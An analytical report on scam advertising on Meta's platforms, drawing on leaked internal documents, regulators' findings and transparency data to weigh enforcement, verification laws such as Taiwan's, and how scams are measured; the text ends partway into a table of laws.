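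According to a February 2025 document, Meta's team for vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions in the first half of that year that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake counted towards the total. "We have specific revenue guardrails," a manager wrote. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

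In November 2024, Meta staff estimated that scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure, brought in $3.5 billion every six months. The $135 million limit is under 4% of that. But when Meta removes a scam ad, another advertiser usually takes the space, so the company loses only the difference in price. If the limit applied to the net loss, the team could have removed far more than $135 million worth of scam ads.

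Meta's wider plans also lend some support to Stone's account. Executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, then to 6% in 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The planned cut for 2025, 2.8 percentage points, is almost 19 times the supposed limit of 0.15%. Meta could hardly have planned it if that had been a strict limit on the whole company's gross loss.

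The Santa Clara complaint points out that Meta can meet targets of this kind simply by growing. In 2024, 10.1% of revenue was $16.6 billion. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, and 7.3% of that is $14.7 billion. At the pace of its ad sales in the third quarter of 2026, 6% would be about $15 billion a year. Meta could hit its targets for both years and still earn nearly as much from banned ads as before. It has not said whether it met them.

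Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion and wrote that revenue from the legally risky scam ads would almost certainly exceed any settlement. According to the November 2024 document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. These companies spent $18.4 billion with Meta in 2024. Meta staff estimated that 19% of the company's revenue from China came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. They also believed that about a quarter of all such ads worldwide came from China.

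In the second half of 2024, a special anti-fraud team cut the share from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies, and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By mid-2025, the share had risen to about 16%.

According to a late 2024 document, the team was asked to "pause" because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Stone said that Meta had always intended the team to be temporary. He also said that Zuckerberg did not order it disbanded and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes Stone's public reply that Reuters was "misconstruing and misrepresenting the facts".

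Both accounts may be partly true, since a worldwide effort can take staff away from the country with the worst problem. In February 2025, though, managers gave up trying to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of ads from elsewhere and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said Meta did this to focus on the most serious harms worldwide.

The figures are a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so other changes could have affected them. Staff noticed that scams on Meta's platforms decline worldwide during China's Golden Week holiday in October, but one week could explain only part of such a large drop over six months.

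A change in honest advertising could also have moved the percentage. The Chinese retailers Shein and Temu, which Meta's staff did not consider part of the fraud problem, were spending a combined $17 million a day in mid-2024, a rate equal to about a third of Meta's revenue from China. If they had cut their budgets in 2025, the banned share would have risen even without any more scam ads. But even if both had stopped advertising, it would have risen only from 9% to about 14%.

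The share fell while the team was working and rose after it was gone, which is better evidence of enforcement's effect than a single change would be. Enforcement seems very likely to have caused much of the fall. It is less clear which of Meta's later decisions caused the rise, because several came close together.

The return of the smaller agencies probably contributed little to the rise from 9% to 16%. Lazarus puts their number at 4,000. They brought in $240 million a year, about half of it from ads that broke Meta's rules. That half, about $120 million, is less than a tenth of the rise, which equals about $1.3 billion a year at 2024 revenue. Stone said Meta froze new agencies again in late 2024 because of their high rates of misconduct.

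Meta's protection of accounts at its large partner agencies may matter more. When software flags one of their ads, the ad stays up until a person reviews it, which can take days or never happen. Staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to succeed "by gaining massive impressions". The faster the delivery system finds an audience, the more people see a scam ad before anyone reviews it.

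In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 Chinese accounts had run $28 million of banned ads in a month, with over three quarters of the spending from protected accounts. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible. Another replied that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the figures were not final and that the company had removed many dozens of accounts.

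Rob Leathern, who once led advertiser integrity work at Meta, told Lazarus that the company could measure each agency's violation rate and drop the worst. The 2024 results suggest that such measures can work, since Meta halved the share of banned ads in about six months, apparently without changing what its delivery system optimizes for. Optimization can amplify only the scam ads that get through, and in China that number seems to have depended heavily on enforcement.

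### Other companies and newer evidence

Whoever leaked the documents chose which ones to pass on, and Reuters chose which to describe. The documents are strong evidence of what Meta's staff believed and what rules they worked under, but weaker evidence of how much fraud there was, because outsiders can't check how staff made the estimates or whether colleagues later corrected them.

Independent figures from banks and regulators make Meta's own estimate that its platforms were involved in a third of successful US scams look reasonable, although they cover only particular kinds of payment. A British regulator found that Meta's platforms were involved in 54% of losses from payment scams in 2023. The Santa Clara complaint quotes a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta accounted for nearly half of the scams that JPMorgan Chase customers reported on Zelle, a US payment service, between the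 summers of 2023 and 2024.

The *Journal*, which had also seen internal documents, reported that Meta had made scam enforcement a lower priority and put more weight on avoiding wrongful removals, which fits the 95% threshold.

Meta's documents contain a few comparisons with its competitors. In April 2025, staff reviewed online forums where fraudsters discuss their trade and concluded that "it is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google." Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found that TikTok was "stricter" and that Google required thorough identity checks. Meta had no obvious reason to flatter its rivals in private, so these judgements deserve some weight. But they concern how easily scammers can place ads, which is weak evidence of how many scam ads people see on each service.

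Platformer notes that no platform publishes what share of its ads are scams. Without that figure for Google or TikTok, nobody can tell how unusual Meta's numbers are, and it would be a mistake to apply them to other companies.

Several lawsuits have followed, but much of their evidence comes from the same Reuters reporting. The US Virgin Islands repeatedly cited the first Reuters report when it sued in December 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). The Next Web's *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* reports that both the county and the Consumer Federation of America relied on the documents Reuters had described. Repeating the $7 billion figure in several complaints doesn't make it more certain. Rhode Island has also sued Meta over scam ads, according to a Reuters report listed by the podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech in *Meta Had A Lotta Scams, Lotta Scams, Lotta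 Scams*.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence, including Meta's answers to the Commission's questions and complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to adapt its systems to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, often automatically. It said the risk had stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four yearly risk assessments.

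Meta can still inspect the file and reply to these preliminary findings. The Commission's public summary gives no period for the billions of impressions in the EU, so it does little to check Meta's estimate of 15 billion showings a day. If users there saw a twentieth of those showings, EU impressions would pass five billion in a week.

Meta could publish an updated estimate itself, as it does for other harmful material. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook as 0.15% to 0.16%. The same summary gives the number of scam ads Meta removed, but not the prevalence of scam ads that users saw.

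## Published enforcement figures and ad libraries

Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. Of these, 602 million broke the policies most closely associated with scams. The rest broke rules on matters such as trademarks, gambling and sexual content, so quoting 8.3 billion as the number of scam ads overstates it almost fourteenfold. Google also suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, 4 million of them for scam-related activity.

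Google blocked 8.3 billion ads in 2025, up 63% from 5.1 billion in 2024, but it suspended fewer accounts. Shopifreaks' *Google blocked a record 8.3 billion ads in 2025* (2026) reports that Google attributes the rise partly to scammers' use of generative AI, and the drop in suspensions to software that targets individual ads instead of whole accounts. That change alone can raise the count of blocked ads, because a scammer whose account stays open after one blocked ad can submit fifty more, and Google can count them all. Suspending the account after the first ad would add only one to the count.

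Google reports that, of the 8.3 billion bad ads it caught, it stopped over 99% before anyone saw them. Up to 83 million therefore ran before Google stopped them, and Google doesn't say how many views they got. The percentage also excludes bad ads that Google never caught.

Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Removal before a report is a weaker standard than Google's, because an ad can run for days and cost people money without being reported. At a press briefing in March 2026, reporters asked David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, whether the company tracks its revenue from ads it later identifies as scams. He gave no figure, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*.

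### Why removals can't show prevalence

Prevalence here means the share of ads shown that are fraudulent. Removals depend on how many scam ads people submit and what share the software catches, and the published totals give neither number. In the made-up example below, a platform runs 10,000 ads each year, and every ad gets the same number of views.

| Year | Scam ads submitted | Share caught | Removed | Still run | Prevalence |
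|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 200 | 2% |
| Second year, twice as many scam ads | 2,000 | 80% | 1,600 | 400 | 4% |
| Second year, better detection | 1,700 | 94% | 1,600 | 100 | 1% |
| Second year, half as many scam ads | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 | 1% |

If scammers submit twice as many ads and detection stays the same, removals double and so does the share of scams among the ads people see. Better detection can also double removals while halving that share. The platform could report the same increase in removals in both cases. If scammers submit half as many ads, removals halve, which looks like weaker enforcement even though users see fewer scams.

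Ad-writing software makes removal counts even harder to interpret. A scammer can use it to turn one pitch into a hundred variants. If the platform catches them all, it counts a hundred removals instead of one, but nobody is any safer than if it had caught a single ad. If it misses one in five, about twenty get through, whereas a single ad would have had a one-in-five chance of getting through.

Outside counts suggest that Meta's total is incomplete. Corrons and colleagues identified 4.5 million English-language scam ads in Europe in 23 days. At that rate, there would be about 72 million a year, nearly half the number Meta removed worldwide in all languages. This annual estimate is probably too high, since some of the ads will have started before the 23 days began. But English-language ads in Europe are unlikely to make up close to half of the world's scam ads.

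### Reports under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish content moderation figures twice a year. The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025 and break the figures down by content type, country and month, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the format will make it easy to compare platforms in areas such as scams and fraud.

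Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, so the two sources should agree. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked eight platforms and found large mismatches. The table shows, in millions, the actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules. Only YouTube's figures separate ads from other content, and all the figures in the table cover every kind of violation.

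| Service | Public database | Platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn (owned by Microsoft) | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 |

The database shows Facebook taking more action than TikTok, but the reports show TikTok taking far more, so which platform appears to police itself harder depends on the source.

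YouTube's ad counts agree well, but its accuracy figures raise a different problem. Google reported a recall of 99.96% for ads on YouTube, meaning that its software caught all but four in every 10,000 violating ads. It also reported a precision of 96.27%, the share of flagged ads that really broke the rules, and an accuracy of 97.70%, the share of all decisions that were right. If the three figures describe the same sample, they reveal what share of that sample, v, broke the rules. The software missed 0.0004v and wrongly flagged about 0.0387v, and together these errors make up the remaining 2.3%:

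**0.0004v + 0.0387v = 0.023, so v ≈ 0.59**

It is hard to believe that 59% of the ads people see on YouTube break its rules. Google probably measured its software on ads that already looked suspicious, or on everything advertisers submitted, including large amounts of junk that never ran. Either way, we can learn little from the 99.96% figure about the ads that reach viewers. Facebook reported a recall of only 52% for its automated moderation, and the comparison by Trujillo and colleagues gives no separate figure for ads. Facebook's number may be lower only because its test was more realistic.

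Counts of outside complaints are also hard to reconcile. The DSA gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with expertise in illegal content. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026), the Lithuanian trusted flagger Debunk.org reported that, after receiving its notices, Meta removed 26,255 Facebook pages in 2025 that were linked to fraud, illegal gambling and impersonation of public authorities. Debunk.org estimated that the pages had run 5.9 million ads.

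Yet Facebook's report lists just 1,116 actions prompted by trusted flaggers in the second half of the year. One action might cover many pages, most of the removals might have come before July, or Meta might record them as made on its own initiative. Totals also depend heavily on whether they count pages or ads, since those pages averaged about 225 ads each.

### Why fewer user reports may not mean fewer scams

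Meta also points to falling complaints. In Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025), the company put the fall in user reports of scam ads at more than 50% over 15 months. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a figure of 58% over 18 months in the Reuters reporting by Horwitz and Tham. These are percentages without the underlying number of reports, which depends on more than the number of scams:

**reports = views of scam ads × share of viewers who recognise the scam × share of those who report it**

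If users see scam ads 10 million times, recognise them as scams half the time and report 1% of those they recognise, they file 50,000 reports. If better fakes cut the share they recognise from 50% to 21%, reports fall 58% to 21,000, even though people see just as many scam ads. More precise delivery could have the same effect by keeping scam ads away from sceptics.

Recognition of scams probably didn't fall that far in 18 months, so some of the drop is likely real. But the drop is strongest as evidence about clumsy scams, which people notice.

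Scammers can also move to fakes that fewer people recognise. User reports involving the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%, according to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), but scammers increasingly pose as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers instead. Many people know that a film star is unlikely to be selling them shares, but that gives them no reason to doubt a local adviser they've never heard of. Meta also says in the report that some users took AI-made bait posts for ordinary junk and so may never have reported them, and it warns against relying on user reports alone.

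The reporting system also affects the count. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission objected that Facebook and Instagram lacked a simple way to report illegal content. GeekRadar's *The EU wants Meta to tackle scam ads* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the Commission legally bound Meta to its promise of a reporting tool that users can reach in two clicks. If the tool works, reports from the EU could rise in 2027 even if scams become less common.

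### What ad libraries hold and omit

An ad library lets outsiders search for the ads themselves. Meta's library is most detailed for ads about politics and social issues. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), a study of climate advertising, combined the library with a separate Meta dataset that goes back to August 2020 and covers the audiences advertisers tried to reach. Meta relies partly on advertisers to declare that an ad is political, and uses software and human reviewers to look for undeclared ones. A scammer who declares nothing may therefore stay out of the most detailed records.

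The details that ad libraries give about ordinary commercial ads depend on the country. In the United States, Meta's library omits how much advertisers spent on these ads and how many people saw them. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to keep each ad on file for a year after it was last shown, along with the number of people it reached and the main targeting criteria. The law doesn't require them to publish what the advertiser paid.

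When a platform removes an ad for breaking the law or its own rules, the DSA requires it to replace the ad's content and the buyer's name in the library with the reason for removal. This keeps scams from circulating in the library, but it also deprives researchers of the text and pictures they most need, so they have to copy a scam ad before the platform removes it.

The libraries also don't record whether the platform's AI tools wrote an ad, which objective the advertiser chose or how the software divided the budget among variants. A researcher who finds a hundred versions of a fake investment offer therefore can't tell from the library whether Meta's model wrote any of them.

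Ad libraries are the best public source for finding scam ads in bulk. A study for Austria's regulator identified more than 634,000 fraudulent or problematic ads on Meta's platforms within three months, according to MLex's *Scam ads on Meta platforms pose systemic risk, Austrian regulatory study says* (2026). Debunk.org put the combined reach of the ads it helped remove at 2.34 billion, though that total counts many people more than once.

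Meta has also influenced what people find in its library. Internal documents that Reuters described in December 2025 show that staff cleaned up the results of searches regulators were likely to make. In Japan, where Meta feared a requirement to verify every advertiser, staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people searched for most, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the scam ads that came up. Stone replied that ads removed from the library also disappear from Meta's platforms.

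Stone's reply is correct, and users in Japan presumably saw fewer scams because of the clean-up. But the clean-up also makes the library an unreliable measure of how many scams remain. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running, and a regulator's usual searches would find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 removes 5% of the scams, but the regulator now finds none and may conclude that the problem is over. An auditor could avoid this by drawing a new random set of search terms from a long list each time.

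### What victims report

Figures from banks and consumer agencies don't depend on what a platform chooses to remove. The best-known British figure comes from the payments regulator, which put Meta's platforms' share of payment scams at 54%. Reuters' wording doesn't make clear whether that is a share of cases or of the money lost. If 54 of every 100 victims lose £500 each to a fake shop on Facebook and the other 46 lose £5,000 each elsewhere, Meta accounts for 54% of the cases but only about 11% of the money.

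The 54% seems more likely to be a share of cases, because scams on social media include many small purchases. If so, it is good evidence that people often meet scammers on Meta's platforms, but it shouldn't appear in an estimate of how much money they lose there.

The Federal Trade Commission put reported losses to scams that began on social media at $2.1 billion for 2025. The total was $0.26 billion in 2020, and people lost more on Facebook in 2025 than on any other platform, according to Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026). Platforms introduced AI ad tools during those years, but the eightfold rise can't show that the tools contributed, because individual losses may have grown and more victims may have come forward over the same period.

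Meta tends to emphasize that scams reach people through many channels. Its threat report cites a 2026 Gallup survey, which Meta helped to fund. In the survey, Americans encountered scams by phone call and text message as commonly as on social media, email and messaging apps. This is compatible with the Federal Trade Commission's data, in which social media scams account for the largest losses, because scams differ in how much they take. Most people hang up on a bad phone scam, while a fake investment club can take a victim's savings.

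The consumer federation BEUC puts European consumers' fraud losses at up to €4.2 billion in 2024, but that figure includes scams that didn't start with an ad. Banks could help measure the share that did by asking each victim whether the first contact was a paid ad and, if so, on which platform. BEUC's members also gathered evidence in 13 countries between December 2025 and March 2026 and found financial scams widespread on Meta, TikTok and Google.

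### How to measure prevalence and test for amplification

A platform can measure the prevalence of scam ads by drawing a random sample of ad views and having trained reviewers label each one. Sampling views instead of ads weights each scam by how often people see it. Meta measures violent content with labelled samples, but the overview of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 still includes no equivalent measure for scam ads. In March, Meta had said only that its data on fraud would become more comprehensive.

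Measuring the share of scam ads would take a smaller sample, because they seem to be more common. If about 3% of ad views are of fraudulent ads, close to the 2.8% that Corrons and colleagues found in Europe, 10,000 labelled views would give an estimate accurate to about a third of a percentage point.

Fraud is harder to label than violence. A fake shop can look just like a real one, and scammers sometimes show reviewers a harmless page and victims a different one. Reviewers would have to visit the page as an ordinary user, then check again after a couple of months, when complaints and bank disputes have come in. They would also have to keep their standards fixed. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and ran its reviews.

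To examine the role of AI, the platform would split the sample by whether its own tools had made any part of the ad. Suppose the true prevalence is 3.5% among views of ads made with the tools and 3.0% among the rest. About 20,000 labelled views from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Ali and colleagues, an academic team, classified more than 32,000 ads by hand, so Meta could certainly label enough views.

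A higher rate of fraud among ads made with the tools wouldn't prove that the tools help scams spread, because scammers might simply prefer free software. The platform would also have to sample the auctions, including the ads that lost, to see whether scams win more often than other ads. If scams make up 2% of the ads entering auctions but 3% of the winners, the auction has increased their share by half.

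Some of that increase might come from scammers' higher bids. Meta could measure how much comes from personalised delivery by rerunning the recorded auctions with one average action rate for each ad instead of a separate prediction for each user. If the scams' share of wins dropped back to 2.2%, personalisation would account for most of the increase.

Testing whether the software favors false promises when it chooses among versions of an ad requires a separate comparison. Reviewers would label every version, including those the software had dropped, without knowing which had done well. If 10% of the versions contained a false promise but received 15% of the views, the software would be giving them 50% more views than an even split would.

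## Effects of policy changes, advertiser verification and new laws

No platform has published tests like these, but companies and governments have changed the rules for ads several times since 2023. Researchers can treat each change as a rough natural experiment, studying it as if they had arranged it themselves. If scam ads become rarer after a new rule, the rule may be the reason, but other things usually change at the same time.

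### What the written rules miss

Whether a scam breaks a platform's rules depends heavily on how those rules are worded. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 scams, and its staff found that only 23% violated company policy. The other 112 or so included job ads from people falsely claiming to represent major technology companies, according to Reuters reporting republished by The Pulitzer Prizes.

Some of this gap is hard to avoid. An ad for a designer bag at 80% off might be for a real clearance sale, and whether it is fraud depends on whether the bag arrives. A ban on advertising discounts above 70% would catch many fake shops, but also honest shops holding January sales. Written rules therefore tend to cover what a reviewer can see in the ad.

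The fake job ads are harder to excuse, because a reviewer can check whether an advertiser works for the company it names. In April 2025, Meta staff found $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister. One document contained the comment "Current policies would not flag this account!" Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company removed the ads for other reasons. Meta could close gaps like this one by rewriting the policy.

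Loose wording in the rules matters more when software writes and tests the ads. If sixty of a scammer's hundred drafts break a written rule, the software can still look for the most effective of the other forty. If Meta trains its detection software on its reviewers' decisions, the 112 scams would count as examples of acceptable ads.

The police chose the examples and may have picked ads that Meta had already failed to remove, so the 23% isn't a detection rate for Singapore as a whole.

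### Impersonation: suspended accounts and matched faces

In 2024, Google changed its misrepresentation policy to suspend advertisers who promote impersonation ads. Rodriguez (2025) says in *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI* that Google permanently suspended more than 700,000 accounts and that reports of such ads fell by 90% that year.

The drop in reports is probably too large to be explained only by people failing to recognise the scams. Even if better fakes had halved the share of viewers who noticed the fraud, views of the ads would still have had to fall by 80% to produce that drop. It is less clear that the policy caused it, because Google also assigned over 100 experts to the problem and made more than 50 improvements to its language models for enforcement in the same year.

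Meta has relied more on matching faces, as its *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024) explains. Software first screens every ad. If it suspects a scam that uses a public figure's image, it compares the face in the ad with that person's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. If the faces match and Meta determines that the ad is a scam, the company blocks it.

The comparison uses an embedding, a set of numbers that represents the features of a face. Meta deletes the facial data from the ad immediately but keeps the embedding of the public figure for up to 12 months before making a new one, according to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams*. Because the comparison happens only after the software flags an ad as suspicious, it can't catch a fake that the software doesn't flag.

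By September 2025, the system covered nearly 500,000 public figures. In tests, it more than doubled the number of celebrity scam ads that Meta detected and removed. Relative to all ad impressions, user reports of such ads fell by 22% in the first half of 2025.

Those two results are compatible if Meta was catching few of these ads before. Let c be the share it caught. If that share doubles, the share that gets through falls from 1 − c to 1 − 2c. A 22% fall then means:

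**(1 − 2c) / (1 − c) = 0.78, so c ≈ 0.18**

Meta would have gone from catching 18% of celebrity scams to catching 36%. This assumes that scammers submitted the same number of ads, that reports rose and fell with the ads that got through, and that the whole platform matched the test. The last assumption is doubtful because face matching reached the UK and the EU only in March 2025, and public figures there have to opt in. The true starting share could therefore have been higher.

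Google's 90% and Meta's 22% aren't directly comparable, because Google reports the fall in reports over a year, while Meta gives a rate per impression over six months. Face matching is little use against the fake doctors and financial advisers that scammers increasingly use instead of celebrities, because a person invented with AI has no profile picture to match.

### Taiwan requires identity checks

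Advertiser verification is an identity check that an advertiser must pass before its ads run. The best evidence of its effects comes from Taiwan, because Meta studied the results there.

Taiwan's government began with investment ads in 2023. Criminals were using the names of people such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Sophie Chang, whose husband founded the chipmaker TSMC, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Regulators told Meta to verify financial advertisers and respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but still didn't satisfy the regulators.

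Taiwan then passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which took effect on July 31, 2024 (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2024). *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, by the law firm Winkler Partners, explains the duties of the four companies the Act covers: Meta, Google, TikTok and the owner of the messaging app LINE. Since January 1, 2025, they have had to verify who places each ad and who pays for it, and generally name both. They can use methods such as one-time passwords or bank account checks, depending on the risk. When the authorities report a suspected scam, the platform has 24 hours to remove or block it and must suspend the advertiser's account for a reasonable period.

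Meta staff expected a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. They calculated that the total would exceed the company's profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Staff also estimated that 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules against false advertising or banned products, which implies total ad revenue there of about $1.9 billion a year. Their calculation is plausible, since fines for about 10,600 ads would have equaled that revenue. Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline.

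The actual fines were much smaller. In May 2025, the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million over two ads that didn't disclose who was behind them (Taipei Times, 2025). It fined Meta another NT$15 million for 23 cases of the same offence, according to a later Taipei Times report (2025). The two fines work out to roughly $17,000 and $22,000 per ad, around a tenth of what Meta staff had feared. In August, the ministry added NT$2.5 million because Meta failed to remove false ads within 24 hours of notice from the Taipei city government (Taipei Times, 2025). For a company of Meta's size, the threat of a fine for every ad probably mattered more than the fines it eventually paid.

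There is some outside evidence that Meta enforced the rule. When Horwitz of Reuters bought his test ads, Meta's system blocked him from showing them in Taiwan or in Singapore, which also requires verification.

### Why the estimates range from 29% to 96%

In Meta's tests, advertiser verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the countries that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation over the past year had cut investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94%.

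The ministry's figures reflect other measures besides verification. Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform, opened a portal where citizens could report fraud, and set up partnerships to detect scams. The figures include the effects of those measures over a year, while Meta measured the immediate effect of verification.

The ministry also counted only investment and impersonation scams. If these made up 30% of all scam ads, and 95% of them disappeared while other scams stayed the same, the total would fall by 28.5%, almost exactly Meta's figure. Both estimates could therefore be correct even if their timing and method had been the same. Some scammers may also have switched products, such as from fake shares to fake supplements, which would lower the ministry's figures without protecting as many people.

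Another of Meta's findings helps explain why verification alone has a limited effect. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. Suppose this means that their ads broke the rules twice as often, and that they accounted for 45% of advertising, as they did of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024. If every advertiser then behaved like the verified ones, violations would fall by:

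**0.45 / 1.45 ≈ 31%**

This is close to Meta's 29%, though the unverified share in Taiwan may have been different. Under the same assumptions, about 12% of advertising from verified businesses would still break the rules. An identity check doesn't prevent a real company from selling goods that never arrive.

Scammers can also evade identity checks. Propellerfish, the consultancy that studied Meta's Chinese business, found that scammers use AI tools to make fake documents in case Meta asks for proof of identity. It also found that buying an account was "trivially easy". Renting an agency's account, as Horwitz did in his test, lets a scammer use the agency's identity.

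Verification has not stopped scammers from trying to advertise in Taiwan. Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads there between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告* (蘇, 2026) reports that over 3.1 million of those were removed in 2026. That is about 480,000 a month, up from about 350,000 a month before 2026. Removal counts don't measure how many scams people saw.

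Meta's priorities make before-and-after figures harder to interpret. Under its October 2024 strategy, the company concentrated on countries where it expected regulators to act soon. A country about to pass a law would therefore also get extra enforcement from Meta, and the law could be credited with the effects of both.

### How blocked ads moved to other countries

Many scammers advertise in several countries at once. When Taiwan blocked unverified advertisers, Meta's delivery system showed their ads more often in the other countries they had chosen. According to a March 2025 document, the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the harm would move there too.

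In a made-up example, a fake investment club spends $300 a day on ads in each of three countries: Taiwan, Japan and Malaysia. At $10 per inquiry, it gets 30 inquiries a day from each country. Taiwan then blocks the ad, and the software moves that $300 to the other two countries. The ad had already reached the people there who were most likely to respond, so the additional inquiries cost $12 each.

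| Country | Inquiries before | Inquiries after |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 30 | 0 |
| Japan and Malaysia | 60 | 85 |
| Total | 90 | 85 |

Taiwan has solved its problem, but the scammer has lost only five inquiries. Meta's documents don't give the real rate of displacement, but it was probably high, because they show that the company recouped much of the revenue it lost from blocked ads.

This is the clearest documented case of delivery optimization moving fraud from one group of people to another. The software would also redirect the budget of a legitimate shop that failed Taiwan's check, so the case doesn't show that it favors scams. The effect also doesn't depend on AI-written text.

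Displacement also makes a law's effect difficult to measure. If ads blocked in Taiwan move to Japan, scams increase in Japan because of Taiwan's law. A study that uses Japan to estimate what would have happened in Taiwan without verification would then overstate how effective verification is.

Meta staff concluded that verifying advertisers would only move scams to other countries unless it was "enforced globally". Briefing notes for Mark Zuckerberg included a warning that other governments might respond to the increase in scams with their own crackdowns. Reuters couldn't establish whether he saw the notes.

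### What worldwide verification would cost

Meta staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion. Blocking those who remained unverified could also eventually reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion at 2024 levels. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted at least $20 per advertiser. At $20 each, $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks, so the estimate presumably included other costs or many short-lived accounts.

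Not all of the 4.8% that Meta would lose would be a loss to society. Some of that money would come from scammers, whose victims would be better off if Meta turned it away. The rest would come from honest businesses that failed the check or skipped it, and their lost sales would be a drawback. The documents don't show how much would come from each group.

According to the documents, Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. In late 2024, staff planned to announce that Meta would verify all advertisers, but the company postponed and then cancelled the announcement. Instead, it adopted what the documents call a "reactive only" stance, accepting universal verification only where lawmakers required it.

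An internal Meta playbook set out how to delay laws requiring advertiser verification. About a year before expected regulation, Meta would offer a voluntary system and ask for time to try it. Six months later, it would require verification from "new and risky" advertisers. If a mandatory rule still came, staff would ask for an extension. Japan, where Meta also cleaned up its ad library, never imposed the verification requirement the company feared.

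Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside "other, higher-impact tools". The 29% result supports his view that verification is not enough by itself, since most scam ads apparently survived the check. But that is a weak reason to avoid verification, because few single measures would remove more than a quarter of scam ads at once. Requiring it worldwide would also prevent much of the displacement.

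Meta has since moved closer to what its staff proposed. Meta (2026) announced in March that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. Verification will cover the highest-risk categories, and the remaining 10% is supposed to come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops.

At the pace of Meta's ad sales in the third quarter of 2026, that 10% would be about $25 billion a year, more than the $16 billion the company once projected it would earn from scams and other banned ads. The exemption could therefore still allow a lot of fraud. How much will depend largely on how well Meta identifies low-risk advertisers, because a scammer's new account may look very much like a new ice cream shop's.

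Meta has also introduced narrower checks in individual countries. In Thailand, the checks apply to advertisers who meet Meta's risk criteria (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). In India, Meta asks advertisers of securities and investments for their registration with the market regulator, or for other proof if they are exempt (Meta, 2025).

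Licence checks are better than identity checks at stopping fake investment clubs, because a scammer with a genuine passport still has no licence to sell investments. Google also uses licence checks and is extending them to more European countries. The checks have helped it block or remove 327.8 million unauthorized financial ads worldwide, according to Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe*. But they don't stop fake shops, and a scammer can try to avoid them by advertising a "trading course" instead of an investment.

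### The law in December 2026

Governments differ mainly in whether they require verification and who bears the loss when a scam succeeds.

| Law | What platforms must do | From when | Who pays the victim | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
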